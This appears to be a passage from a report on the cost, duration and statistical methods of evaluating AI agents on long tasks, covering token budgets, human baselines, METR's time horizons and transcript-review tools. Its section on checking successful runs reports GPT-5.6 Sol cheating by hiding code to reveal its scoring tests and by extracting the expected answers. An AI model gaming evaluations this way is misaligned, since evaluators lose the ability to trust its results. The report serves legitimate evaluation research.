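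The cost of evaluating a model also includes work before and after the runs. METR sets up access to the model, tries it on a small separate set of tasks to choose a harness, and then starts about 1,000 runs. It often has to restart some because the software or a task breaks. Kapoor and colleagues had already paid for one harness's runs when they found that the answers had leaked into its examples, and they had to discard the results.

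### Longer tasks need more tokens

The cost of a single run depends on how long the evaluator lets the agent work. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from the AI Security Institute, presents data on the fewest tokens that any tested agent needed to solve each task. The data cover 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of the Institute's own cyber tasks. In both sets, the tokens needed rise with the time a skilled person needs:

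tokens = a × L^e, with e between about 0.7 and 1.0

The constant a sets the scale. A task twenty times as long needs twenty times as many tokens if the exponent is 1, and about eight times as many if it is 0.7. The Institute summarizes the relation as thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. This summary is looser than the formula, since even with an exponent of 1, a 40-hour task reaches a billion tokens only if a one-hour task takes 25 million.

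A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. If the limit is 10 million tokens, a run that would have succeeded after 30 million counts as a failure, while a run on a one-hour task fits well within the limit. These extra failures on long tasks make the fitted curve underestimate the agent's time horizon. In the simulated network attack that the Institute estimates would take an expert 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens.

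When the Institute raised the token budget on its cyber tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million, the 80% time horizon of the leading models rose from about 2 hours to about 14. The budget grew 20 times and the horizon about 7 times, so each doubling of the budget lengthened the horizon by a little over half. Among models released in the past year, the horizon also grew about 60% faster at the larger budget. If the same held for the doubling time of 4.7 months that the Institute had earlier estimated at the smaller budget, that doubling time would fall to about 2.9 months.

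The gain is expensive because a run uses its whole token budget unless it succeeds first. For 71 tasks with five runs each, as in the Institute's tests, a limit of 50 million tokens per run allows up to 17.8 billion tokens per model. At an illustrative average price of $1 per million tokens, that would cost up to $17,750, compared with about $890 at the lower limit.

A low cap can keep a nearly saturated suite useful for ranking models, but the time horizons measured under it are too short. In a July note, METR (2026) quotes the Institute's explanation that without the 2.5-million cap, success rates would be too high to calculate time horizons.

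More tokens do not always help. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models on five public benchmarks with limits of 5 to 30 million tokens per run. Going beyond the usual budget added an average of 11.7 points on a set of hard mathematics problems and 11.9 on a broad exam of expert knowledge. These gains varied widely across models, with a spread of about 11 points on the mathematics problems and 10 on the exam. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests agents on fixing real software, most of the gain came below the usual limit of 16 million tokens, and another 14 million per run added 0.3 points.

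An evaluator wants to stop at the smallest budget after which scores stay flat, but can find that budget only by paying for runs beyond it. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, performance levels off at some number of tokens in every period, but the largest useful budget grows from one generation of models to the next.

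Budgets on this scale already restrict what researchers can test. McFadyen and colleagues made about 23,900 runs on the five public benchmarks, close to the number in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Their limits allowed up to 329 billion tokens, more than 130 times what the leaderboard used, although many runs stopped early. *When Agents Slow Down* (September 2026) gave each agent five sessions per problem, with up to 100 million tokens in each session. It used only 14 problems to stay within its computing budget, which still allowed up to 7 billion tokens per agent. At the same illustrative price, that is up to $100 per session and $7,000 per agent. The price per token could be lower, because these totals include text that the model reads again from memory, for which companies usually charge less.

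### Is an hour of agent work getting more expensive?

Using a fixed 3% means assuming that computing grows in proportion to task length. In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord questioned that assumption, asking what a model costs per hour of human work when it attempts a task at its own 50% horizon, and whether that hourly cost is rising.

Ord read the costs off a chart that METR had published with its evaluation of GPT-5. On that chart, a human engineer costs about $120 an hour regardless of task length. Agents' lowest hourly rates are between $0.40 and $40, but their rates rise as they approach the longest tasks they can do. GPT-5 cost about $13 per human-hour on 45-minute tasks and about $120 on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 per human-hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half, where it succeeded half the time. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly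 costs. Ord concluded that part of the METR trend may come from unsustainable spending, with practical use falling further behind the headline figures.

His sample was small, and he warned that METR had only estimated the prices of the OpenAI models. Some models also did not submit answers until their budget had nearly run out, so it is hard to tell where their performance leveled off.

*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, separates two reasons a run can cost more. An agent may spend more because the task is bigger, as a person would, or it may spend more relative to what a person would cost for the same task. Only the second kind of increase leads toward agents that cost as much as people. Redwood Research expects an agent's cost to rise in step with the human cost up to some task length, beyond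 which each extra hour of horizon costs more and more. A better model then mainly extends the range in which the agent's cost stays a constant fraction of the human cost. The post illustrates this with made-up data, and the author suspects that most of the progress in 2025 was of this kind. The exceptions include a few results, such as the gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, that probably did depend on spending much more relative to people.

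Ord replied that METR's curves fit the idea of a cheap early range even better than Redwood had assumed, because horizons at first rise faster than spending. But the curves of successive OpenAI models cross, so a newer model is sometimes more expensive at the same length, and the lowest cost per hour had still been rising from one model to the next. Redwood answered that METR's curves show what an agent had done when it was cut off. An agent that knew its budget was small would work differently, and the cost at short lengths would probably be lower. METR's note on metrics raises the same issue for people and agents, since someone with a day to work chooses a different strategy from someone with a week, and adds that nobody knows how large the effect is.

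The AI Security Institute's formula gives Redwood some support. An exponent of 1 or less means that tokens per human-hour stay level or fall as tasks get longer. At 0.7, a 160-hour task would use less than half as many tokens per human-hour as an 8-hour task. But the formula uses the successful run with the fewest tokens by any agent, which may come from an efficient model on an easy-to-check task. It also leaves out token prices and failed runs.

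METR's note quotes a 2026 study that found a fixed level of ability becoming "dramatically cheaper over time", while the best available performance kept requiring more spending. Redwood's argument fits the first trend, and Ord's worry fits the second. Evaluators who want to know a new model's limit have to pay for its best performance. METR sets its token limits high enough for success rates to level off, and it told Ord that it often goes well past that point to be sure. If an attempt cost as much as a person, as Ord calculated for GPT-5 on two-hour tasks, computing in the worked example would cost $1.08 million per model for 40-hour tasks, twice as much as the baselines.

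### How fast the bill grows

At the current pace, agents' time horizons grow about tenfold a year, and tasks have to lengthen at the same rate to keep finding the agents' limits. The 30 tasks would have to grow from 40 hours to 400 hours each within a year, which would raise the cost of their human baselines from $540,000 to $5.4 million. Skilled people do not get cheaper as tasks lengthen, and they would probably fail more of the longer tasks.

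The computing cost for each model would also grow tenfold, from $32,400 to $324,000, if it stayed the same fraction of the human cost. Falling token prices could offset some of that increase, but it would be larger if the fraction rose at the limit of a model's ability, as in Ord's figures. The cost of grading hardly changes for tasks that a program can score, but human graders need more time for longer work.

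Human baselines are therefore both the largest cost of a long suite and the one most certain to keep growing. They are also the easiest to cut, because an evaluator can replace them with estimates. In 2025, Rein was unsure whether METR could afford to keep timing people once tasks lasted weeks or months. An evaluator that gave up baselines would still pay $2.6 million for computing to test eight models on 400-hour tasks, even at 3%.

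## How long does an evaluation take, and how soon is it out of date?

Even with an unlimited budget, an evaluator would need time to test a model. METR could in theory finish all the runs for one model in about a day, but with the work before and after them, the evaluation takes at least a week or two. Developers keep releasing models in the meantime, so a result sometimes comes out shortly before a newer model overtakes the one tested.

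### From access to verdict

For an unreleased model, METR's staff first set up access controls and learn how the developer's interface behaves. For a model that anyone can download, they look for a hosting company that runs it correctly and keeps no data, because METR's tasks are private.

Choosing a harness can take more time than an evaluator has. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, in November 2025, it wanted to know whether the model would perform better with OpenAI's own harness than with METR's. It could not run both on exactly the same tasks. On partial evidence, the model's 50% horizon was below an hour with OpenAI's harness and 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's. METR judged that a better harness was unlikely to change its conclusions, but it never finished the comparison.

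After the runs finish, some failures turn out to be caused by faulty tests. METR's staff read many failed runs by an earlier version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and identified seven problematic tasks. Some were ambiguous, and others relied on tools that the agent did not have. Excluding them raised the agent's time horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR warned that this procedure is biased because its staff looked for faults only in tasks the agent had failed.

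Successful runs also need checking, because models sometimes cheat. METR (2026) found in June that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would score it, and in another it extracted the source code that contained the expected answer. When METR discarded the cheating runs, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks, and the confidence interval for its estimate ran from 13 hours to 11,400 hours. METR called none of its estimates robust. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of others, but this conclusion relied on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, which METR could have consulted without running any tasks.

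The developer may also review the text before publication. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's posts on both models.

METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and published the result on May 8, between five and ten weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and METR added it to its chart on February 4. Claude Opus 4.6 replaced it at the top of the chart 16 days later.

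### How long evaluators get before release

METR got access to an earlier version of GPT-4.5 one week before OpenAI released the model in February 2025, according to a copy of METR's report on Longterm Wiki. METR needs at least a week to complete an evaluation, even when nothing goes wrong.

In September 2026 METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days and published its summary on the day Anthropic released the model. METR used five tasks instead of its suite of 228. One was a low-budget version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and five difficult tasks similar to that research are probably more relevant to that question than hundreds of shorter ones. But five tasks give little basis for estimating a success rate, and METR described the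 evaluation as preliminary.

Developers have more time with their models than outside evaluators do. OpenAI spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses in the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol, and continued testing while a small group of partners used it in a limited preview. Its staff may use a model long before outsiders can test it. In a forecast that accompanied its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had been using equally capable models internally for 60 days before the release. In that case, an evaluator given access two weeks before the release would start more than six weeks after OpenAI's staff.

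In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to a different arrangement, which gives six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators with standing access can start before a model is finished and continue after it launches.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16 and launched GPT-6.2 Astra the next day. One of the assessors, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A four-month assessment of each new model could not be finished in time for its release, and neither could one as long as METR's study of AI research at Anthropic, which ran for 11 weeks by the dates in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*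 (2026). Such work is better suited to questions about a company's practices, which change more slowly than its models. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) had already announced a plan to assess the risk from each developer periodically instead of focusing on single models.

### What can run in parallel

Evaluators can shorten an evaluation by doing runs in parallel. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, gave seven models 36 research engineering tasks, three times each, with a limit of 2 to 12 hours per run. The 756 runs would have taken between 63 and 378 days if done one after another for their full time. The researchers started in June and finished by July 10, spending about $100,000 on model use. They had generally chosen each company's latest model when the study began. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol, the successor to the GPT-5.5 they were testing, before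 the last runs ended. The paper came out in August.

Adding computers shortens a single long run much less than it shortens a batch of separate runs, because each step in a run depends on the results of earlier ones. At four times human speed, an agent needs about 42 hours for a task that takes a person a working month. If the software breaks near the end, the evaluator may have to repeat all 42 hours. An agent can hand parts of the work to copies of itself, but this helps little on METR's tasks because they are hard to split up.

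Human baselines take even longer to collect. Several people can attempt a month-long task at once, but each will need at least about a month. If someone gives up or finds a fault in the task in the third week, the evaluator may lose the time already spent. These delays postpone the release of a suite but do not lengthen the evaluation of each model, because evaluators normally time people before the model arrives.

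### Reading the transcripts

Evaluators can also divide transcripts among several readers, but longer runs produce far more text for each reader. In *Transect*, an October 2026 paper from the AI Security Institute and the company Meridian Labs, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues describe evaluations that produce millions and sometimes billions of tokens. They argue that reviewers' time cannot grow in proportion to the volume of transcripts and the pace of releases. Reviewers need to know the subject and connect events far apart in the transcript.

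The paper examines a run in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 tried to write a machine learning paper on a question that human researchers had already answered in unpublished work. The agent started 79 sub-agents, copies of a model that each do part of the work, and these generated 89% of the run's nearly 13 million tokens. One person would need about 680 hours, or 17 working weeks, to read everything, assuming three-quarters of a word per token and 240 words a minute. Reading a run of a billion tokens would take one person 26 years full-time.

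Ten readers could read the 13 million tokens in under two weeks, but each would see only a tenth of the run. A reader of the final pages might find a confidently stated result without knowing that the agent had abandoned an experiment that contradicted it much earlier. To divide the text by topic instead, someone would first have to read it to find where each topic occurs.

Transect is a software package that maps an agent's run for reviewers. It places every output on one timeline, and simple programs mark recorded events, such as messages from the human operator or points where the agent compressed its memory. Language models then divide the run into phases, using a list of activities that the evaluators wrote for that kind of test. Each label links to the passage it describes, so reviewers can check it.

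In the example, the labels showed that the agent spent most of its effort on operational work and writing the manuscript. There was little sign of a sustained period of forming hypotheses, which a grade for the finished paper would not have revealed. But the labels are judgments made by language models. The software can ask several models for the same label and report how often they agree, though the paper warns that agreement does not show that a label is correct. An expert has to compare labels with the transcript to establish that. The expert's work then grows with the number of labels that need checking, which is much smaller than the number of tokens.

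Pilditch and colleagues show how an evaluator could learn more from each run in the weeks available. They do not claim to solve the problem of small samples, since understanding a run better does not increase the number of runs.

### How long a suite stays useful

A suite's useful life depends on how far its evaluation horizon lies beyond the ability of current agents. If the best agent's horizon is h today and doubles every D months, it reaches h × 2^(T/D) after T months. Setting that equal to the suite's evaluation horizon L gives

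T = D × log₂(L / h)

Suppose the doubling time is four months and the suite can measure horizons up to 16 times as long as the best agent's when work on it begins. The best agent would reach that limit after four doublings, or 16 months. If a suite takes six months to build, this one can be used for 10 months after its release. To have a replacement ready by then, the evaluator has to start building it four months after releasing the first.

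L is the evaluation horizon, not the length of the longest task. For METR's January suite, setting L to 30 hours instead of 16 would overstate the time until the suite is out of date by more than three months.

The result is also proportional to the doubling time, which is uncertain. In January, METR calculated doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days from different starting years. With L/h at 16, these give 26, 17 and 12 months.

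Because T grows with the logarithm of L, each doubling of task length adds only D months. The time people need to do the tasks doubles with every doubling of length. The table assumes a current horizon of 16 hours, a doubling time of four months, and one round of baselines at 167 working hours a month, with every person working at the same time:

| Evaluation horizon | Months until agents reach it | Months for baselines | Months left |
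|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours | 13.5 | 1 | 12.5 |
| 334 hours | 17.5 | 2 | 15.5 |
| 668 hours | 21.5 | 4 | 17.5 |
| 1,336 hours | 25.5 | 8 | 17.5 |

Beyond about six working months, longer tasks shorten the suite's useful life. If people have to repeat the baselines because the first round exposes faults, suites of 334 and 668 hours both last 13.5 months, and the longest lasts 9.5 months. These figures leave out the time for writing the tasks. They also make long suites look better than they are, because tasks must be somewhat longer than the evaluation horizon they support. An evaluator that estimates human times instead of measuring them avoids this limit.

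Agents outgrew METR's January suite sooner than the formula predicts. At 3.6 months per doubling, the suite should have lasted until late July, but METR published its warning on May 8, after 99 days. The formula is based on smooth growth, but horizons jump when a company releases a much better model, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6 in February.

Kinniment and colleagues published the replacement on November 20, about 9.7 months after the January release. At 3.6 months per doubling, agents' horizons grow about 6.5-fold in that time. For more than six of those months, METR had no suite that could bound the best agents' horizons, which grew about 3.4-fold in the meantime. To last another 9.7 months, a suite released in November would need an evaluation horizon about 6.5 times the best agent's, or 195 to 260 hours if the best agents can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours, as Todd's extrapolation suggests.

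Choosing L means forecasting h some months ahead, and such forecasts have proved inaccurate. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR staff member, revises an earlier forecast that the best agents would reach a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. After Opus 4.6, the forecast rose to more than 100 hours. A suite reliable up to 50 hours would have looked sufficient under the earlier forecast but too short under the later one.

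### How soon the next model arrives

New models usually replace the leader sooner than agents outgrow an evaluation suite. Epoch AI found that the lead on its capabilities index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that models held it for a median of about seven weeks. If an evaluator gets access to a leading model only on release day and needs two weeks, the model would typically stay in the lead for about five weeks after the result. If an evaluation takes as long as the one of Mythos Preview, the model may already have been overtaken by the time the result is ready.

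This matters less for tracking the trend than for judging a particular model. If horizons double every 110 days, they grow by about 36% in seven weeks. The upper end of METR's interval for Opus 4.5 was 130% above the estimate, even on the enlarged suite, so a full evaluation of each new leader often could not distinguish it from the last one. Evaluators measuring the pace of progress can therefore skip models and lose little, but those deciding whether a particular model is safe to release must evaluate that model, since it may be far above the trend.

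A model can also change without getting a new name. On August 6, less than six weeks after METR published its results for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI put a more capable version into ChatGPT under the same name. The earlier version remained in the company's coding tool, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) distinguishes the two by their month of release. Anyone who relies on an evaluation of "GPT-5.6 Sol" has to know which version the evaluator tested.

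Evaluators can try to keep a conclusion valid for longer by adding a forecast. In November 2025, METR combined its uncertainty about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon with a range of possible growth rates. It used the 97.5th percentile of the results to derive a worst-case horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes for OpenAI's models by April 2026. METR considered even a 20-hour horizon too short for agents to speed up AI research more than tenfold or to survive on their own outside human control, so it judged the risk from OpenAI's models over the next six months to be very low.

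Anthropic's Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours when METR tested it in March, longer than the worst case METR had forecast for OpenAI. In June, METR measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours under the standard scoring, but the figure is far higher if runs in which the model cheated count as successes. The forecast may therefore have held for OpenAI, but it would have been too low for the whole industry within five months.

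## Can cheaper methods stretch short tests to cover long tasks?

An evaluator who cannot afford a suite of month-long tasks, or cannot finish one before the next model is released, can try to get a similar answer with less work. Some methods predict how an agent would do on tasks it has not attempted. Others get more information from each hour of testing.

### Extrapolating from shorter tasks

An evaluator can fit the usual logistic curve to an agent's results on tasks of up to a day, then use the curve to predict its success rate on tasks of a week or a month. The prediction costs nothing beyond the short tests and, in the worked example, would replace human baselines costing $2.16 million for 30 tasks of 160 hours.

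It works only if the time a task takes people keeps predicting how difficult the task is for agents. Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen tested that link in their re-analysis of METR's data, which found the nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. They replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve that never falls and is shared by all 26 AI systems. They divided METR's 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted the curve to four groups at a time and predicted the results on the fifth. The curve did better than the line on all 12 measures of accuracy, though for most individual systems the difference was too small to rule out chance.

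Most of the accuracy gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which fall in the flat stretch. For the strongest systems, the line and the curve are nearly the same, so METR's formula describes them well up to about 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the line continues past that point. Another flat stretch or a steep one could begin there, and checks on the straight-line formula would not reveal it. The known flat stretch covers a 15-fold range of task lengths. If a similar one ran from 30 hours to 450, or nearly three working months, an agent with a 30-hour horizon would need only slightly more ability to reach 450 hours. On the current trend, going from 30 to 450 hours would take almost four doublings, or about 14 months. With the slope for Claude Opus 4.5, the straight line gives an agent with a 30-hour horizon a 17%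 chance on a 450-hour task, but on a flat stretch the agent's chance would stay close to 50%. On a steep stretch, the line would instead overstate what agents can do.

Time-horizon curves also leave open why agents fail on long tasks. An agent might run a steady risk of a fatal mistake in every hour of work, or its risk might change as the work goes on. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), which re-analyzes METR's runs, the curves cannot identify the rate of failure within a task, but repeated runs can. Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate λ per hour on a given task, so that it completes a task of t hours with probability e^(−λt). If λ varies between tasks according to an exponential distribution with mean 1/h, the average success rate is

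p(t) = h / (h + t) = 1 / (1 + t/h)

This is METR's logistic curve with b = 1. The same curve results if all tasks are alike and the agent's risk of failure falls the longer it works. Both explanations give the same time horizon but different success rates for a particular kind of job. An agent that completes 90% of one-hour jobs of a given kind would complete 35% of ten-hour jobs of that kind if its hourly risk of failure is constant, and 47% if its risk falls in this way.

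METR's repeated runs suggest that tasks differ a great deal in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that a system's runs on a given task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If the runs had been independent, with the success rates that METR's formula predicts, the figure would have been about 60%. But the estimates in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* assume that the spread of difficulty is the same at every task length, which nobody can check for lengths no suite contains.

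Even within the measured range, the time a task takes humans can be a poor predictor of whether an agent will succeed. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's attempt to extend the method to video-understanding tasks, where human time predicted success poorly, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a broad range of work tasks. METR's software tasks are also unusually tidy. METR rates them on 16 factors that make work messy, and according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the average score is 3.2 and no task scores above 8. Predicting success on a month-long job in a company therefore means extrapolating from tidy work to messy work as well as from short tasks to long ones.

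### Estimating task lengths

Evaluators can also build the long tasks but have experts estimate how long people would need, instead of timing people on them. If three experts each spent an hour on each of 30 tasks, at $150 an hour, the estimates would cost $13,500 regardless of task length. The evaluators would also not have to wait months for people to finish.

METR already uses expert estimates for most of its long tasks. Fithian and Nguyen put the share at 29% across the whole suite.

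Random errors in the estimates have little effect on the average. If each of 31 estimates were off by a factor of two in a random direction, the average would typically be off by about 13%. Random errors also make the fitted curve somewhat too flat, which overstates an agent's chances on tasks well beyond its horizon. Errors shared by all the estimates are worse because they do not average out.

METR found an error of that kind when it asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the hours of work behind each record in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality in the shortest time. Claude based its estimates on the code changes, discussions and logs for each record. METR compared six of the estimates with the contributors' own recollections, which added up to about 140 hours, and found that Claude's total was 37% lower. One contributor remembered 40 hours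 of reading and experiments that had led to a small change in the code, and Claude estimated about seven. Yet Claude's estimates for whole submissions agreed closely with its estimates for their parts, with a correlation of 0.88, so asking it again would not have exposed the error.

METR corrected for the gap by multiplying the model's estimates by 1.58. The correction came from only six cases, so its 95% interval was wide, from 1.07 to 2.62. Multiplying a time horizon by a factor in that range would be equivalent to between 11 days and five months of progress at the current pace.

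A suite builder could do the same by timing people on a few long tasks and correcting the estimates for the rest. With three people on each of six tasks, the timing would cost $432,000 at 160 hours per task, a fifth of the full price. But the uncertainty shrinks only with the square root of the number of timed tasks, so halving it would require timing 24 tasks, most of the suite.

Evaluators who only need to compare models may not need to express ability in hours. Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model gives each system an ability score based on which tasks it solves and how difficult they are. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), more closely than the horizons from the researchers' own flexible curve do. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR's method may be measuring this general ability more than a length of time. But a score without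 units is harder to use in a safety rule about a week of autonomous work and, like other measures, it stops distinguishing between agents once they solve nearly all the tasks.

### Running only the informative tasks

Once a suite exists, evaluators do not have to give every task to every model. They learn little about a new agent from a task that nearly every agent passes or nearly every agent fails. In the statistical model behind most such tests, the information from one attempt is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. The information is highest when p is 50%, and falls to 84% of that maximum at 30% or 70% and to 19% at 95%.

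In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Franck Ndzomga proposed running new agents only on tasks solved in 30% to 70% of earlier attempts. This cut the number of tasks by 44 to 70% across eight agent benchmarks. Tests made of single questions often shrink much more, from thousands of questions to a few hundred, because they start out larger than agent benchmarks, which have only dozens or hundreds of tasks.

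Small selections of tasks preserved the ranking of agents well. With the best selection method in each test, the rank correlation with the full benchmark was between 0.90 and 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical order. Even in the worst case, about 90% of pairs of agents were in the right order. The selected tasks were less reliable for absolute scores. They predicted 90% of the variation in full scores at best, but only 65% when agents used an unfamiliar harness and 54% when Ndzomga split the agents at random.

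A time horizon depends on absolute success rates, so the filter works better for ranking agents than for METR's chart. It also discards the tasks that almost every current agent fails, and a suite needs those tasks to set an upper bound on what the next agent can do. Ndzomga advises running the full benchmark at the start, to check for drift, and whenever capabilities jump. Evaluators of leading models are usually dealing with such a jump.

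The filter also cuts costs by a smaller share than it cuts tasks. For strong agents, the easy tasks are mostly the short ones, so the filter tends to keep the long, expensive ones. In a suite with ten tasks each of 1, 4 and 16 hours, dropping the one-hour tasks removes a third of the tasks but only 5% of the hours. The filter does not reduce the cost of baselines, which the evaluator has already paid for.

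### Checkpoints and partial credit

If an agent fails all five attempts at a 40-hour task, a pass-or-fail score shows only that its success rate is probably below 45%. Checkpoints, where a program or a person scores the work so far, show whether it failed in the first hour or the last. The UK AI Security Institute uses the steps of its 32-step network attack as checkpoints to compare models that all fail to finish.

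METR's review of capability metrics describes how to convert partial credit into hours. The evaluator scores people's work at several points to produce a curve of human score against time. An agent's result is the time people take to reach the same score. METR considers this "much more statistically efficient" than pass-or-fail scoring. People who give up partway would still add points to the curve, while the usual method ignores their attempts. But measuring a whole curve takes more work than measuring a single completion time, and the method has no advantage if the score jumps from zero to full marks at the end, as it does for a program that works only once the last part is in place.

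Evaluators could save more time by dividing a task into stages and starting a new run at each stage from a correct state prepared in advance. A 160-hour task would become ten 16-hour stages that can run in parallel. The chance of completing the whole task is then the product of the stages' success rates. An agent that passes each stage 90% of the time would complete the task about 35% of the time (0.9^10).

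Ten runs of each stage use about as much computing as ten full runs, but the standard error of that 35% is about 12 percentage points, compared with 15 for the full runs. The gain is much larger when the task is far beyond the agent's ability. If the agent passes each stage 60% of the time, it would complete the task about 0.6% of the time, and ten full runs would almost certainly all fail. The stage runs would still give an estimate of its success rate that is accurate to within roughly a factor of two.

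Multiplying the stage results assumes that the stages are independent and that the prepared states resemble those the agent would have reached by itself. But a prepared state gives the agent some of the knowledge it would otherwise have had to gain in earlier steps, and removes the effects of its own mistakes. A new run also begins with an empty memory, whereas the agent in the research run that Pilditch and colleagues examined had to compress its memory eight times, and each time could have lost something it needed later. The product is therefore likely to overstate success on the whole task.

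### Graded results under a spending cap

METR's expenditure horizon uses a graded score but compares agents and people by money instead of time. Evaluators plot the score that each achieves against spending on labor, tokens and experiments. The horizon is the largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as people:

expenditure horizon = sup { x ≥ 0 : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x) }

Here s_A(x) and s_H(x) are the scores that an agent and a person reach with x dollars, and sup stands for the upper limit of the set.

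METR expects the two curves to cross because agents tend to do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. If an agent beats a person who has $1,000 to spend, running it twice won't necessarily beat a person with $2,000. According to METR, this is because agents can find only certain kinds of improvement. A second run looks for the same kinds, while people go on to find others. An agent's lead on a short test is therefore weak evidence of how it would do with a larger budget.

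METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which contributors had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. Interviews with two prolific contributors implied about 14 hours of work for each 1% speedup, and the language model's corrected estimates implied about 16. METR valued the work at $150 an hour and rounded the cost to $2,500 per 1%. It then gave six models one run each, with up to $10,000 to spend over five days, starting from the March 2026 record of about 86 seconds.

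GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but METR reran their solutions and found that the apparent gains were only noise. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest horizon, at $3,300, and achieved a speedup of about 1.5%. GPT-5.5 was second, with a horizon of $2,300 and a speedup of about 1%. The contest's maintainer considered only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's suitable for the project, and rejected one change from each model as brittle. The rejected change from GPT-5.5 froze part of the language model being trained when that model was about to reach the target.

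The method can cover long work without new baselines. METR estimated that the contest's whole history took about 1,650 hours of skilled work, or ten working months, which would have cost about $250,000 to commission. METR needed only the public records, the language model's estimates and two interviews. This kind of graded score also does not saturate while there are improvements left to find.

The result depends heavily on the assumed cost of human progress:

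| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumption changes Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120, and the ranking of the two models reverses at the lowest cost. The highest figure exceeds the $10,000 limit on any run, so it relies on extrapolation. With one run per model, the trial cannot show how much of the gap is due to luck.

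METR limits the method to problems with a well-defined score that improves fairly smoothly and is cheap to check. A developer may also have trained its models on a public contest. When METR started runs from a much older record, it found that the models' training data contained later solutions. The method also gives no horizon for an agent that beats people at every budget, which would be the most important result. The trial did not include the newest models, and The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* lists Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 among those missing.

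### AI-written tasks and AI-read transcripts

Building and checking tasks takes the most skilled labor, so evaluators would save a lot of work if models could do it. But models cannot yet do the most important part, which is designing useful evaluations. Newsroom America reported that METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for the November update useful.

Models are more useful for reading the records of agents' runs. Transect, which maps an agent's run on a timeline, uses language models to label each phase of the work. This requires evaluators to make many choices, such as which model does the labeling, how to define the categories and how much text each label covers. Pilditch and colleagues warn that reasonable choices can together produce findings that nobody can reproduce. Their software therefore uses a fixed list of categories for each kind of test and records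 every model's answer. When a single model does the labeling, a second model can review the labels that the first gave inconsistently or with low confidence, plus a random sample of others.

A reviewer who checks 50 randomly chosen labels and finds no mistakes can be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of all labels are wrong. The labels for sub-agents need the most checking because Transect classifies sub-agents by the instructions they received, which may differ from what they did, and because sub-agents produced most of the text in the example run.

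### Which methods extend reach

A method extends the evaluation horizon only if it helps to show how often agents fail at longer tasks.

| Method | Does it extend the evaluation horizon? | What it saves |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | Only if human time keeps predicting difficulty | The whole cost of longer tasks |
| Estimated task lengths | Yes, with a risk of shared error | Most baselines and the wait for them |
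| Mid-difficulty filter | No | 44 to 70% of the tasks per model |
| Stages with prepared states | Yes, but probably overstates success | Clock time, and runs on very hard tasks |
| Expenditure horizon | Yes, for optimization problems | New baselines, where records exist |
| AI-designed tasks | Not yet | Nothing so far |
| AI-read transcripts | No | Reviewers' time |

Of the methods that extend tests to longer tasks, estimating task lengths applies most widely. For the 160-hour tasks in the worked example, estimates could cut the cost of baselines from $2.16 million to $13,500, and the filter could cut the cost of computing per model from $129,600 to between $39,000 and $73,000. But somebody still has to check that each task is solvable, and doing every task once would cost $720,000. Evaluators can avoid most of that cost by adapting work that people have already finished, as long as the solutions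 are not in the models' training data.

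## What does deployment feedback show that tests cannot?

Even the easiest way of extending tests to long tasks requires somebody to find the tasks and check that they can be solved. People who use agents at work do much of this as part of their jobs. A researcher who gives an agent a bug to fix has picked a problem that matters, and usually finds out within days whether the fix holds. Deployment feedback is the evidence from such use, inside or outside the company that built the agent.

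### The case for learning from real use

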